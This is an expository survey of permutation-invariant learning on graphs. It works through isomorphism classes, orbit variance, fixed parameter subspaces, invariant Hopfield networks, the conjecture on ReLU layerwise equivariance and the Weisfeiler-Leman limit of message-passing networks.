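# Permutation-invariant learning on graphs: whether trained neural networks respect graph isomorphism

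## Graphs, node relabelling and what an invariant function is

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each linking two nodes. The definition gives the nodes no order, but a computer needs one to store the graph. Someone who stores a molecule as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, has to number the atoms, and a different numbering produces a different file for the same molecule. If a model's output changes with the numbering, it depends on how the molecule was stored, even though the molecule is the same. Permutation-invariant learning on graphs deals with this problem. Researchers can build the model so that the numbering has no effect on its output, or they can leave the model unconstrained and see whether training removes the dependence.

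The graphs here are simple and undirected: edges have no direction, no node links to itself, and two nodes share at most one edge.

### One graph, many tables of numbers

Take the path on four nodes, a chain with three edges, and number its nodes 1, 2, 3, 4 from one end to the other. Its adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for each node, with a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if an edge links nodes $i$ and $j$, and a 0 otherwise. Now swap the numbers 1 and 2, so that the chain runs 2, 1, 3, 4. The matrix before and after:

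$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&0\\1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&1\\0&0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad PAP^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1&0\\1&0&0&0\\1&0&0&1\\0&0&1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $P$ is a permutation matrix, with a single 1 in each row and each column. Multiplying by $P$ on the left reorders the rows, and multiplying by its transpose $P^{\top}$ on the right reorders the columns to match. A relabelling is any such permutation of the node numbers, and it changes the matrix but not the graph.

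Half of an adjacency matrix is redundant, since the entry for nodes 1 and 3 repeats the entry for nodes 3 and 1. The edge vector keeps one entry per pair, so it has $v(v-1)/2$ entries for a graph on $v$ nodes. With the pairs in the order 12, 13, 14, 23, 24, 34, the path is 100101 and its relabelled copy is 110001. In *Implicit Bias and Invariance*, Murray, Chan and colleagues (2025) give graphs in this form to Hopfield networks, a simple kind of neural network that stores patterns.

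Relabelling the nodes of a four-node graph rearranges the six entries of its edge vector, but only in 24 of the 720 possible ways. Because of this restriction, relabelling preserves the graph's structure. For example, 20 edge vectors on four nodes contain exactly three ones, and arbitrary rearrangement could turn any of them into any other. Relabelling can turn one into another only if both belong to the same group: the 12 paths, the 4 stars (one node linked to the other three) or the 4 triangles with a node left over.

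Two labelled graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the nodes of one can produce the other. A graph's isomorphism class is the set of all labelled graphs on the same node set that relabelling can produce from it. This class is an example of an orbit, which is the set of inputs that a group of permutations can produce from one input. A collection of permutations is a group if it contains the inverse of each member and the result of applying any two members in turn.

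Four nodes allow 24 relabellings, but the path has only 12 labelled copies because it has two automorphisms, which are relabellings that leave its matrix unchanged. One keeps every label in place, and the other reverses the chain by exchanging 1 with 4 and 2 with 3. Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz (2026), in *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions*, use the general rule that composing one isomorphism between two graphs with the automorphisms of the first graph yields all the others. Two relabellings therefore lead to each copy of the path, giving 24/2 = 12 copies. For any graph on $v$ nodes, the number of members in the class is $v!$ divided by the number of automorphisms.

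Symmetric graphs therefore have small classes. Murray and colleagues use an eight-node graph whose class has 2,520 members, so it has 16 automorphisms. They also use a 20-node graph made of two groups of ten, with every edge between the groups and none inside them. Its class has only 92,378 members. A 20-node graph with no automorphism except the trivial one has 20! labelled copies, about $2.4\times10^{18}$, which is too many for any training set to hold.

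### Invariant and equivariant functions

A function $f$ of the adjacency matrix is invariant if

$$f(PAP^{\top})=f(A)$$

for every graph and every relabelling. The number of edges is invariant. So is any real property of a molecule as a whole, such as whether it dissolves in water, and a model that predicts such a property from the graph ought to be invariant too. "The number of edges at node 1" is not: in the example above it goes from 1 to 2 when the numbers 1 and 2 change places.

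Some tasks want an answer for each node, for instance which accounts in a social network are fraudulent. Invariance would be the wrong requirement there, because the list of answers has to follow the list of nodes. The right one is equivariance:

$$F(PAP^{\top})=P\,F(A).$$

The function that counts the edges at each node is equivariant. The counts are (1, 2, 2, 1) for the path and (2, 1, 2, 1) for the relabelled path, so each count moves with its node. Outputs can also belong to pairs of nodes. *The general theory of permutation equivarant neural networks* (2020) gives the example of filling in a graph's missing edges, where the output is a matrix that must change from $F(A)$ to $P\,F(A)\,P^{\top}$ when the nodes are relabelled. The paper treats invariance as the special case of equivariance in which permutations leave the output unchanged.

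### Telling different graphs apart

Invariance requires a function to give the same output for isomorphic graphs. It does not require different outputs for non-isomorphic graphs, though people often confuse the two requirements. A function that returns 7 for every graph is invariant but cannot tell any two graphs apart. A function can also separate every pair of non-isomorphic graphs without being invariant. For example, reading the edge vector as a binary number always gives different numbers for different edge vectors, so it separates all non-isomorphic graphs, but it gives 37 for the path and 49 for its relabelled copy.

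The smallest binary number that any relabelling can produce meets both requirements. It is 13 for the path, 11 for the star and 7 for the triangle with a spare node. Picking one standard member of each class in this way is called canonization. Finding the smallest number by brute force takes $v!$ trials.

Cleverer methods exist, but no known method runs in polynomial time on all graphs, even just to decide whether two graphs are isomorphic. Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz proved that $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps suffice for graphs on $n$ nodes, where the exponent grows slowly with $n$. A polynomial-time function meeting both requirements would give a polynomial-time isomorphism test, since one could compute it on both graphs and compare the results. Roth (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs*, concludes that any graph classifier with polynomial running time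 must fail to distinguish some pair of non-isomorphic graphs. That would follow if no polynomial-time isomorphism test existed, but nobody has proved that none exists.

In *On the equivalence between graph isomorphism testing and function approximation with GNNs*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019) proved that, for graphs of a fixed size, a family of invariant functions that can separate graphs is nearly equivalent to one that can approximate any invariant function. Such a family might be all the functions that one network design can compute. It separates graphs if, for every two non-isomorphic graphs, some function in the family gives them different outputs, though no single function has to separate all pairs. It has the second property, called universal approximation, if for every invariant function $f$ and every $\epsilon>0$ it contains an $h$ that stays within $\epsilon$ of $f$ on all graphs.

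A family of functions that can approximate every invariant function can also separate any two non-isomorphic graphs. Let $G_1$ and $G_2$ be non-isomorphic, and let $f$ be 1 on every relabelling of $G_1$ and 0 on every other graph. Since $f$ is invariant, some member of the family is within 0.1 of it. That member is greater than 0.9 on $G_1$ and less than 0.1 on $G_2$, so it separates them.

The converse requires adding a small ordinary network that takes the outputs of several members of the family as input. Two layers are enough when nodes and edges carry labels from a finite set, and three are enough when the labels and the functions in the family are continuous. In the finite case, fix a graph $G$, and for each graph not isomorphic to it, choose a member $h$ that distinguishes the two. For any graph $G'$, add up the differences $|h(G')-h(G)|$ over the chosen members. The sum is zero exactly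 when $G'$ is isomorphic to $G$, so it detects the isomorphism class of $G$. With finitely many classes, a weighted sum of such detectors can reproduce any invariant function. These results describe the functions a family contains and don't determine which of them training will find.

### What training does, and what it might leave behind

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs on the training examples are from the desired ones. Gradient descent works out, for each parameter, which direction of change lowers the loss, moves all the parameters a small step that way, and repeats:

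$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. Nothing in this procedure refers to graphs or to node numbers.

Data augmentation is the usual way to include relabelled graphs in training. The trainer adds relabelled copies of each graph and keeps the desired answer the same. Full augmentation uses every relabelling with equal weight. For the four-node path, this means 24 relabellings, which produce each of the 12 labelled copies twice. For larger graphs, people have to use a random sample. Lelarge's lecture slides, *Deep Learning with Symmetries*, explain that averaging any function's output over all transformations gives an exactly invariant function, whereas augmentation in practice gives a network whose outputs on transformed copies are only approximately equal.

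A weighted sum of the six entries of the edge vector is about the smallest model possible, and it is invariant only if all six weights are equal. Random starting weights will almost never satisfy this condition, and larger networks have conditions of the same kind on their parameters. With weights of 1 on the pairs 12, 13 and 14 and 0 on the rest, the model computes the number of edges at node 1, which depends on the numbering. It can represent this function as easily as the total number of edges. An unconstrained network can represent vastly more functions that depend on the numbering, and several of them may fit the training data perfectly. A low loss therefore does not show whether training has led to a function that ignores the numbering.

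Murray and colleagues ask specifically whether a small random part of an orbit can push an unconstrained learner towards invariant parameters, and so determine what it does on the whole orbit. They distinguish this from ordinary generalization, which concerns accuracy on a fresh random draw. Even a network that is right on 99.9% of the 92,378 members of the 20-node class above is wrong on about 92 of them, and a test on a thousand random members could easily find no more than two of these errors.

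To say how far a trained model is from invariance, one can use its orbit variance, the variance of its output over all relabellings of one graph:

$$\mathrm{OV}_f(A)=\frac{1}{v!}\sum_{P}\bigl(f(PAP^{\top})-\bar f(A)\bigr)^2,$$

where $\bar f(A)$ is the average output over the same relabellings. It is zero when every labelled copy gets the same output. For the number of edges at node 1, evaluated on the path, half the copies give 1 and half give 2, so the orbit variance is 1/4. For node-level outputs one first puts the answers back into the original node order and then compares.

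Experimenters have to sample from large orbits. *When and How to Canonize* (2026) reports a measure similar to orbit variance, the gap between the highest and lowest predicted probability across 64 random members of each test graph's orbit. These orbits seem to come from sign choices for the eigenvectors that mark node positions, rather than from node orders, but the measurement would work the same way for node orders. After training with random augmentation, the medium-sized network of three showed the most leftover variation. The largest had apparently learned the invariance well. The smallest also varied little, but it had hardly learned the task, and its predictions were nearly constant. Low orbit variance therefore means little unless the model is also known to perform the task well. The paper adds that the ordering of the three networks may depend on the random initialization.

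Exact invariance means zero orbit variance on every graph. Approximate invariance means small orbit variance, and whether that is good enough depends on the use. For example, if a classifier answers "yes" above 0.5 and its score for a molecule varies between 0.7 and 0.8 as the numbering changes, the answer is always "yes". If the score varies between 0.45 and 0.55, the answer is unreliable because it depends on the numbering.

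A model can also be exactly invariant on graphs like those in its training data but not on other graphs. For example, the number of edges at node 1 is 2 on a ring of four nodes, however the nodes are numbered, because every node has two edges. If all the training graphs were rings, a network could learn this function, pass every relabelling test on rings, and then give two different answers for the path, depending on how its nodes are numbered.

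## Parameter settings that relabelling leaves unchanged

A weighted sum of edge-vector entries is invariant under relabelling exactly when all its weights are equal. We find the corresponding condition for a whole network by moving the relabelling from the input to the parameters.

### Moving the relabelling from the input to the parameters

Let $x$ be an edge vector, $w$ a vector of weights, and $Q$ the permutation matrix with which some relabelling rearranges the entries of $x$. Then

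$$f_w(Qx)=w^{\top}Qx=(Q^{\top}w)^{\top}x=f_{Q^{\top}w}(x).$$

Relabelling the graph has the same effect on the output as keeping the graph and rearranging the weights. For example, with weights of 1 on the pairs 12, 13 and 14 and 0 on the other pairs, the sum counts the edges at node 1. Exchanging the labels 1 and 2 moves the weights of 1 to the pairs 12, 23 and 24, so the sum counts the edges at node 2.

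The function is invariant exactly when $Q^{\top}w=w$ for every relabelling. (A graph with one edge picks out one weight, so two weight vectors that give the same output on every graph must be equal.) For any two pairs of nodes, some relabelling carries one to the other, so all the weights must be equal.

The same approach works for deeper networks, as Nordenfors, Ohlsson and Flinth (2023) show in *Optimization Dynamics of Equivariant and Augmented Neural Networks*. Their network alternates linear maps $A_i$ with nonlinear functions $\sigma_i$, so that $x_{i+1}=\sigma_i(A_ix_i)$. Suppose a relabelling $g$ acts on the values at layer $i$ through a permutation matrix $\rho_i(g)$. At the input, this matrix is $Q$. For a hidden layer, we have to choose the action. If the layer holds one number per node, we can move the numbers with their nodes, but we can also let relabelling leave the hidden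 units where they are.

The nonlinearities have to be equivariant, meaning $\sigma_i(\rho_{i+1}(g)z)=\rho_{i+1}(g)\,\sigma_i(z)$. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, acts on each entry separately, so permuting the entries before or after it gives the same result. ReLU is not equivariant under sign changes, because changing the sign of 3 and then applying ReLU gives 0, whereas applying ReLU first and then changing the sign gives $-3$.

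Now define the transformed layer

$$A_i^{g}=\rho_{i+1}(g)^{-1}A_i\,\rho_i(g)$$

and feed the network a relabelled input. The first layer gives

$$\sigma_0(A_0\rho_0(g)x)=\sigma_0(\rho_1(g)A_0^{g}x)=\rho_1(g)\,\sigma_0(A_0^{g}x).$$

The permutation has passed through the layer and now multiplies the input of the next one, where the same step applies. After the last of $L$ layers, the network $\Phi_A$ satisfies

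$$\Phi_A(\rho_0(g)x)=\rho_L(g)\,\Phi_{A^{g}}(x).$$

For an invariant output $\rho_L(g)$ is the identity, and relabelling the input then amounts to replacing the parameters $A$ by $A^{g}$.

The fixed subspace consists of the parameter settings with $A^{g}=A$ for every relabelling $g$. It is a linear subspace because these conditions are linear equations in the parameters. The conditions are $\rho_{i+1}(g)A_i=A_i\rho_i(g)$ for every layer $i$, so each layer is equivariant on its own. A network with parameters in this subspace is exactly invariant on every graph it can take as input, or exactly equivariant if its outputs belong to nodes or edges.

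### Averaging over the group

Averaging the transformed copies of any parameter vector $\theta$ gives a point in the fixed subspace:

$$\Pi\theta=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\theta^{g}.$$

Here $G$ is the group of relabellings and $|G|$ is the number of its members. Applying a relabelling $h$ to the average turns each term $\theta^{g}$ into $\theta^{gh}$. Since $gh$ runs through the whole group as $g$ does, the sum has the same terms in a different order.

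The average is also the nearest fixed vector to $\theta$. Let $\varphi$ be any fixed vector. Permuting the coordinates of two vectors in the same way preserves their inner product, so $\langle\theta^{g},\varphi\rangle=\langle\theta^{g},\varphi^{g}\rangle=\langle\theta,\varphi\rangle$. Averaging over $g$ gives $\langle\Pi\theta,\varphi\rangle=\langle\theta,\varphi\rangle$, so $\theta-\Pi\theta$ is perpendicular to every fixed vector. Nordenfors and colleagues call this the twirling formula and also state it for continuous groups, with an integral in place of the sum.

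The projection can be computed for a 20-node graph without summing $20!$ terms, because relabelling only permutes the parameters. It replaces each parameter with the mean of all the parameters that relabelling can exchange it with. For example, on a four-node graph with one weight per possible edge, the weights (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) become six weights of 1/2, and the function changes from the number of edges at node 1 to half the number of edges in the graph. For a linear function, averaging the outputs over all relabellings gives the same result. With a nonlinearity in between, averaging the parameters and averaging the outputs generally give different functions.

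The length of $\theta-\Pi\theta$ is the distance from $\theta$ to the fixed subspace, and it measures how much invariance a network has learned. In the example it is $\sqrt{6\times 1/4}\approx 1.22$. For a linear function, this distance also bounds the orbit variance. The output on a labelled copy $x$ differs from the average output by $\langle w-\Pi w,x\rangle$, so the orbit variance is at most the squared distance times the number of edges. For the four-node path this bound is 4.5, far above the true value of 1/4.

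The raw distance also depends on scale, because doubling all the parameters doubles the distance. Murray and colleagues rescale each network so that its biases have mean absolute value 1 before plotting its learned weights against the fixed subspace. *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025) uses the distance in training, adding a multiple of its square to the loss by analogy with weight decay, which penalizes the squared length of the whole parameter vector.

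### How many parameters survive

Maron, Ben-Hamu and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant and Equivariant Graph Networks*, counted the free parameters of linear maps on adjacency matrices. A linear function from a matrix to a number has a coefficient $L_{ij}$ for each entry, and invariance requires $L_{ij}=L_{p(i)p(j)}$ for every permutation $p$ of the node numbers. A permutation can move position (1, 2) to (3, 1), or (1, 1) to (4, 4), but never (1, 1) to (1, 2), because it keeps equal indices equal and different indices different. All diagonal coefficients must therefore be equal, as must all off-diagonal ones, which leaves 2 free parameters.

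A linear map from matrices to matrices has coefficients with four indices, $L_{ijkl}$, for the contribution of input entry $(k,l)$ to output entry $(i,j)$. Again, two coefficients must agree exactly when their indices show the same pattern of equalities. For instance, (1, 1, 2, 3) and (4, 4, 1, 2) share a pattern: the first two indices are equal and the others differ from them and from each other. Counting the patterns means counting the ways to sort four things into groups:

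- all four indices equal: 1 pattern
- three equal and one different: 4 patterns
- two pairs of equal indices: 3 patterns
- one equal pair and two further values: 6 patterns
- all four different: 1 pattern

There are 15 such patterns, the number of ways to divide four things into groups (the fourth Bell number). Each pattern corresponds to a simple operation. If $i=j=k$ and $l$ differs, the map adds up the off-diagonal entries of each row and puts the sum on the diagonal. Applied to an adjacency matrix, this gives the number of edges at each node. If $i=k$ and $j=l$ with $i\ne j$, the map copies each off-diagonal entry to the same position in the output.

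Equivariance reduces a linear map between matrices to 15 coefficients for any graph with at least four nodes. An unconstrained map for 20 nodes has 160,000. Because the 15 coefficients are the same at each of these sizes, one layer can run on graphs of different sizes. Smaller graphs allow fewer patterns, since four different indices need four nodes. Three nodes allow 14 patterns and two nodes allow 8.

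*Weisfeiler and Leman go Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, describes invariant linear transformations as often rather limited. On simple graphs, a linear invariant function can depend only on the number of edges. The diagonal of the adjacency matrix is zero, so one of the 2 parameters has no effect, and the other multiplies twice the number of edges.

### A Hopfield network on four nodes

For graphs on $v$ nodes, a Hopfield network has one unit for each of the $n=v(v-1)/2$ pairs of nodes, and it gives every edge vector $x$ an energy

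$$E(x;W,b)=\tfrac12x^{\top}Wx+b^{\top}x.$$

The weight matrix $W$ is symmetric with a zero diagonal, and $b$ holds the biases. The network strictly memorizes a graph if changing any single entry of the graph's edge vector raises the energy. Substituting $Qx$ for $x$ shows that relabelling replaces $(W,b)$ with $(Q^{\top}WQ,Q^{\top}b)$.

Four nodes allow 6 possible edges, so there are 6 biases, one for each possible edge, and 15 weights, one for each pair of possible edges. The two edges share a node in 12 of these pairs and are disjoint in the other 3 (edges 12 and 34, 13 and 24, 14 and 23). Invariance requires the same weight $\beta_1$ for all 12 pairs that share a node, the same weight $\beta_2$ for the 3 disjoint pairs and the same bias $\beta_3$ for every edge, which reduces the 21 parameters to 3.

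Murray and colleagues prove that exactly these three parameters remain for every $v\ge4$. The easy direction is that relabelling leaves any setting of this form unchanged, because it sends edges that share a node to edges that share a node, and disjoint edges to disjoint edges.

For the other direction, we start with any setting that relabelling leaves unchanged. We need only the fact that any one-to-one matching between two equally large sets of nodes extends to a relabelling of all the nodes.

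- **Biases.** Match the two ends of one possible edge with the two ends of another. The resulting relabelling carries the first edge to the second, so their biases are equal.
- **Edges that share a node.** Two such edges involve three nodes, one common and two outer. Matching common node with common node and outer with outer carries any such pair of edges to any other, so their weights are equal.
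- **Disjoint edges.** Two of these involve four nodes, and matching all four carries any disjoint pair to any other. This is where $v\ge4$ comes in.

On 20 nodes the same three numbers replace 17,955 weights and 190 biases.

Once the parameters are in the fixed subspace, the network's behaviour on one labelled copy determines its behaviour on all of them. If it strictly memorizes the copy $x$, it also strictly memorizes $Qx$, because the energies match and the one-entry changes of $x$ correspond to those of $Qx$. A weaker version holds near the subspace. Suppose every one-entry change at a single copy raises the energy by at least 1, and let $\eta$ be the distance from the parameters to the subspace, counting each weight twice because it appears twice in $W$. Murray and colleagues prove that every one-entry change at every copy then raises the energy by at least $1-2R\eta$. Moving to the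 nearest invariant parameters reduces this increase by at most $R\eta$, invariance gives the same bound at the other copies, and moving back reduces it by at most $R\eta$ again.

For a graph with $m$ edges and at least one missing edge, $R=\sqrt{m/2+1}$. With three edges on four nodes, any distance below about 0.32 is enough. The condition at the starting copy still matters, because the all-zero setting lies in the fixed subspace but strictly memorizes nothing.

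### The triangle and the star

Three numbers cannot express much about a graph. With invariant parameters the energy is

$$E=\beta_1\,s+\beta_2\,d+\beta_3\,m,$$

where $s$ counts the pairs of edges present that share a node, $d$ counts the disjoint pairs and $m$ is the number of edges. The four-node path has $s=2$ and $d=1$. The triangle with a spare node and the three-edge star both have $s=3$ and $d=0$, so their energies are always equal.

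The coincidence goes beyond the energies. Swapping the possible edges 12 and 34, while leaving the other four in place, preserves adjacency, which here means sharing a node. Edges 12 and 34 are still disjoint, and each still shares a node with all of the other four. The swap turns the triangle 12, 13, 23 into the edges 34, 13, 23, which form a star around node 3. No relabelling could do that, since the triangle and the star are not isomorphic.

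The three-parameter form depends only on which edges share a node, so this exchange leaves invariant parameters unchanged, just as a relabelling does. Invariant parameters therefore strictly memorize the triangle exactly when they strictly memorize the star. Some strictly memorize both but not the path. For example, with $\beta_1=0$, $\beta_2=2$ and $\beta_3=-1$, every one-entry change to a triangle or a star raises the energy by 1, whereas removing an end edge from the path lowers it by 1.

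With five or more nodes, every edge permutation that preserves adjacency is a relabelling of the nodes. The edges at any one node form a set of at least four edges that pairwise share a node, and any set of four or more such edges must have a node common to all of them. The permutation therefore maps the full set of edges at each node to the full set at some node, which makes it a relabelling. A similar limit still applies to larger graphs, for a different reason. The effect of changing one entry depends only on whether the edge is present, how many present edges touch it and how many edges the graph has. On six nodes, a ring of six and two separate triangles match in all three respects. Each graph has six edges, each present edge touches two others, and each missing edge would touch four. Any invariant Hopfield parameters that strictly memorize the ring therefore also strictly memorize the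 two triangles.

### Two meanings of "invariant subspace"

Many papers call the fixed subspace the invariant subspace, but in work on training, a set of parameter settings is invariant if training that starts inside it never leaves. The fixed subspace depends only on how relabelling acts on the parameters, whereas whether training stays inside a set also depends on the data, the loss and the training method.

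Suppose a linear function on four nodes starts with all weights at zero, which is in the fixed subspace, and is trained on the single edge vector 100101 with a desired output of 1. The first step of gradient descent raises the weights on edges 12, 23 and 34 and leaves the others at zero, so the parameters leave the subspace. If the training set instead contains all 12 labelled copies of the path, each possible edge occurs in 6 of them, so the six weights receive equal updates and the parameters stay in the subspace. Nordenfors and colleagues prove a version of this second result for deep networks under conditions on the architecture.

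Training can also preserve a set of parameter settings that is unrelated to relabelling. If two hidden units have the same incoming and outgoing weights, gradient descent updates them identically on any data, so it preserves the set of networks with two identical units.

### Invariant functions with parameters outside the subspace

If a network's parameters lie in the fixed subspace, the function it computes is invariant. A network with hidden layers can also compute an invariant function with parameters outside that subspace, because different parameters can produce the same function.

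Consider a network with four hidden units, where unit $i$ computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(d_i-1)$ from the number $d_i$ of edges at node $i$, and the output is the sum of the four. The output is 2 for the path, 2 for the star and 3 for the triangle with an isolated node. Relabelling the nodes only permutes the hidden units' values, so the sum stays the same.

The measured distance to the fixed subspace depends on how relabelling is assumed to act on the hidden units. If they are assumed to stay in place, relabelling changes the first-layer weights of unit 1, which are 1 on the pairs 12, 13 and 14 and 0 elsewhere. The distance is then $\sqrt{24\times1/4}\approx2.45$, although the function is exactly invariant. Projecting the parameters onto this subspace also damages the network, which then outputs 2 for all three graphs because every unit receives half the total number of edges. If the hidden units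 move with their nodes, the distance is zero. In a trained network the units can be in any order, so the experimenter first has to find out how relabelling permutes them.

A network can be invariant even when relabelling the nodes changes its set of hidden units. For example, on four-node graphs, one ReLU unit can count the edges at node 1 and a second can count the edges among nodes 2, 3 and 4. Neither count is negative, so ReLU has no effect, and adding the two gives the total number of edges, which is invariant. But exchanging nodes 1 and 2 turns the first unit into one that counts the edges at node 2, and the network has no such unit. Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, give a more degenerate case, a hidden unit whose outgoing weight is zero, so its incoming weights can be anything without affecting the output.

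The implications of invariance for a network's parameters depend on which parameter changes leave its function unchanged. If $\theta$ computes an invariant function, then $\theta^{g}$ computes the same function for every relabelling $g$. If two settings that compute the same function can differ only by a permutation of hidden units, each relabelling must correspond to such a permutation, and every layer is equivariant under it. ReLU units also allow a rescaling that multiplies a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive factor and divides its outgoing weights by the same factor.

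In ReLU networks, still other parameter changes can leave the network's function unchanged. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, prove that settings with no such additional changes exist whenever no layer is narrower than the input. Their experiments on randomly initialized networks suggest that these settings become rarer with depth and more common with width. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) constructs networks in which the function computed by each pair of consecutive layers determines that pair's parameters, in the appropriate sense, but the function computed by the whole network does not determine the network's parameters.

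### The conjecture about ReLU networks and its tests

Bökman and Kahl prove that if a two-layer ReLU network with invertible square weight matrices is equivariant as a whole, each of its layers is equivariant too. For larger networks, they published a conjecture at NeurIPS in 2023 about convolutional networks, which process images by sliding small grids of weights, called filters, across them. They conjecture that if mirrored images are as likely as the originals, most networks produced by ordinary training will be close to networks with mirror-equivariant layers. In such a layer, each filter is either symmetric or paired with its mirror image.

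Bökman and Kahl imagine two training runs, the second with mirrored starting filters and mirrored images. Every step of the second run mirrors the first, so it ends with the mirrored network. Entezari and colleagues had earlier conjectured that the hidden units of one trained network can usually be permuted so that averaging its weights with another's reduces performance only a little. Applied to a network and its mirror image, the conjecture implies that permuting the filters roughly undoes the mirroring. To get from this to equivariant layers, Bökman and Kahl also assume that applying the permutation twice restores the original order, which they find plausible but do not prove.

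To test the conjecture, they mirror a trained network's filters, permute the mirrored filters to match the originals, and average the two sets of weights. They call the resulting relative loss of accuracy the barrier. The table gives means over 18 to 24 networks of each type, trained on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs. The invariance error is the relative difference between the outputs for an image and its mirror image.

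| Training | Accuracy | Invariance error | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mirrored images | 87.9% | 0.410 | 5.0% |
| Mirrored images added | 90.1% | 0.282 | 4.0% |
| Mirrored images and a penalty for non-invariance | 89.2% | 0.063 | 0.2% |
| Mirror-equivariant by construction | 89.9% | about 0.000001 | 0.1% |

On the larger ImageNet dataset, networks trained with labels by two standard recipes had barriers of 5.5% and 3.8%, and adding the penalty to the second recipe reduced its barrier to 0.5%. Accuracy fell by 4.4 and 2.9 percentage points for the two standard recipes, compared with the 20 points that other researchers had reported for merging two separately trained networks.

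These results are good evidence that a network trained with a strong invariance penalty ends up with equivariant layers. They are weaker evidence for the conjecture, which concerns training on symmetric data without a penalty. Adding mirrored images lowered the barrier only from 5.0% to 4.0%, though a collection of photographs may already be nearly mirror-symmetric. Four networks trained without labels, on data that included mirrored images, had barriers of 8% to 17%. The method of matching filters also sometimes failed on networks where the right match was known.

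In *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) prove that if a network's function determines its parameters up to symmetries of the hidden layers, equivariance of the whole network implies equivariance of every layer. Inactive or duplicate units may be removed first. The condition holds for tanh networks, where the hidden symmetries are permutations and sign changes. Whether the 
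implication holds for deep ReLU networks remains open. One obstacle is that two ReLU units can pass a signal through a layer unchanged, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)=z$.

GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, satisfies the same identity. Shahverdi and colleagues compare it with tanh in small networks trained on CIFAR10 with a penalty for non-equivariance. They look for the linear transformation of the first hidden layer that best reproduces the effect of mirroring the image. In networks trained to reproduce their input, the typical relative error was 0.029 with tanh and 0.40 with GELU. The GELU error fell to 0.11 after the next linear map, as expected if pairs of units were passing signals through.

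Both sets of experiments concern mirroring, whose group has only two members, whereas graphs on $v$ nodes have $v!$ relabellings. The theorem also assumes equivariance for all real-valued inputs, but edge vectors contain only zeros and ones. Its conclusion can therefore fail for graphs, even with tanh units. Suppose a network has one hidden unit $\tanh(a_ex_e)$ for each of the six possible edges $e$, with six different positive weights $a_e$, and divides each unit's output by $\tanh(a_e)$ before adding. Each term is 1 if the edge is present and 0 if it is absent, so the network counts edges and is invariant on every graph. But no permutation or sign change of the hidden units can match a relabelling that exchanges two edges, because their weights differ.

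## Networks that are invariant by construction

Ordinary training may or may not produce invariant parameters, but a designer can guarantee invariance by choosing an architecture that is invariant for every parameter setting. Such a network can pass values along the graph's edges, stack equivariant linear layers, average its output over node orders, or put the nodes into a standard order before processing the graph. These designs differ in how much computation they need and which graphs they can distinguish.

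### Message passing

A message-passing network keeps a vector $h_u$ for every node $u$ and updates all the vectors in rounds. Following Murphy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2019), in *Relational Pooling for Graph Representations*, we can write one round as

$$h_u^{(t+1)}=\phi\bigl(h_u^{(t)},\ \mathrm{AGG}\{h_w^{(t)}: w \text{ is a neighbour of } u\}\bigr).$$

AGG is a function, such as a sum, whose result does not depend on the order of its inputs, and $\phi$ is a small trainable network that all nodes share. Nodes without features all start with the same constant. After the last round, a readout that is also symmetric combines the node vectors into one output for the graph.

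Suppose a relabelling gives node $u$ the number $p(u)$. The neighbours of $u$ are renumbered with it, so if the vectors of corresponding nodes match before a round, node $p(u)$ collects the same values as $u$ did, and the vectors still match after the round. The node vectors are therefore equivariant, and the symmetric readout makes the output invariant, whatever the parameters of $\phi$. One round needs only two messages per edge.

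The review *Quantum Graph Neural Networks* (2026) notes that aggregating by sum can preserve how often each value occurs, whereas aggregating by mean or maximum loses this information. For example, a node with two neighbours of value 1 and a node with one such neighbour both get a mean of 1, but their sums are 2 and 1.

In the simplest rule, each node adds its neighbours' values to its own. If every node starts at 1, one round gives the three-edge star the values 4, 2, 2, 2 and the triangle with an isolated node the values 3, 3, 3, 1. A readout that sums $\mathrm{ReLU}(h-3)$ then gives 1 for the star and 0 for the triangle. Every invariant Hopfield network on four nodes gives these two graphs the same energy.

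A ring of six nodes and a graph made of two separate triangles give the same totals. Every node in either graph has two neighbours, so every node gets $1+1+1=3$, and a readout that sums the values gives 18 for both graphs. The next round gives 9 at every node, so the totals agree again. No other choice of $\phi$ can distinguish the graphs, because if all the nodes in both hold the same value $c$, each computes $\phi(c,\mathrm{AGG}\{c,c\})$, and their values stay equal in every later round.

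### The Weisfeiler-Leman limit

The Weisfeiler-Leman test, or 1-WL, is an older procedure for showing that two graphs are not isomorphic. As *Random Search Neural Networks for Efficient and Expressive Graph Learning* (2025) describes it, all nodes start with the same colour. In each round, a node's new colour records its old colour and its neighbours' colours, counted with repeats. This repeats until the colouring stabilizes. If any colour then occurs more often in one graph than in the other, the graphs are not isomorphic, but if all the counts match, the test is inconclusive.

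*How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) proved that a message-passing network can separate two graphs only if this test separates them. By induction over the rounds, two nodes with the same colour have the same vector, because their own vectors and their neighbours' vectors matched in the previous round. The paper also proved that if the aggregation and the readout never map two different collections to the same value, a network with enough rounds separates every pair that the test separates. Its Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN) reaches this limit by summing the neighbours' vectors and passing the result through a small feedforward network.

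*Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (2026) points out that the test separates most pairs of non-isomorphic graphs. It fails on two regular graphs, in which all nodes have the same number of neighbours, if both have the same number of nodes and the same number of neighbours per node. The number of triangles is an invariant function, but no message-passing network of this kind can compute it, because such a network gives the same output for the two triangles, where the number is 2, and the ring, where it is 0. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, mentions chemically different molecules that such a network cannot distinguish.

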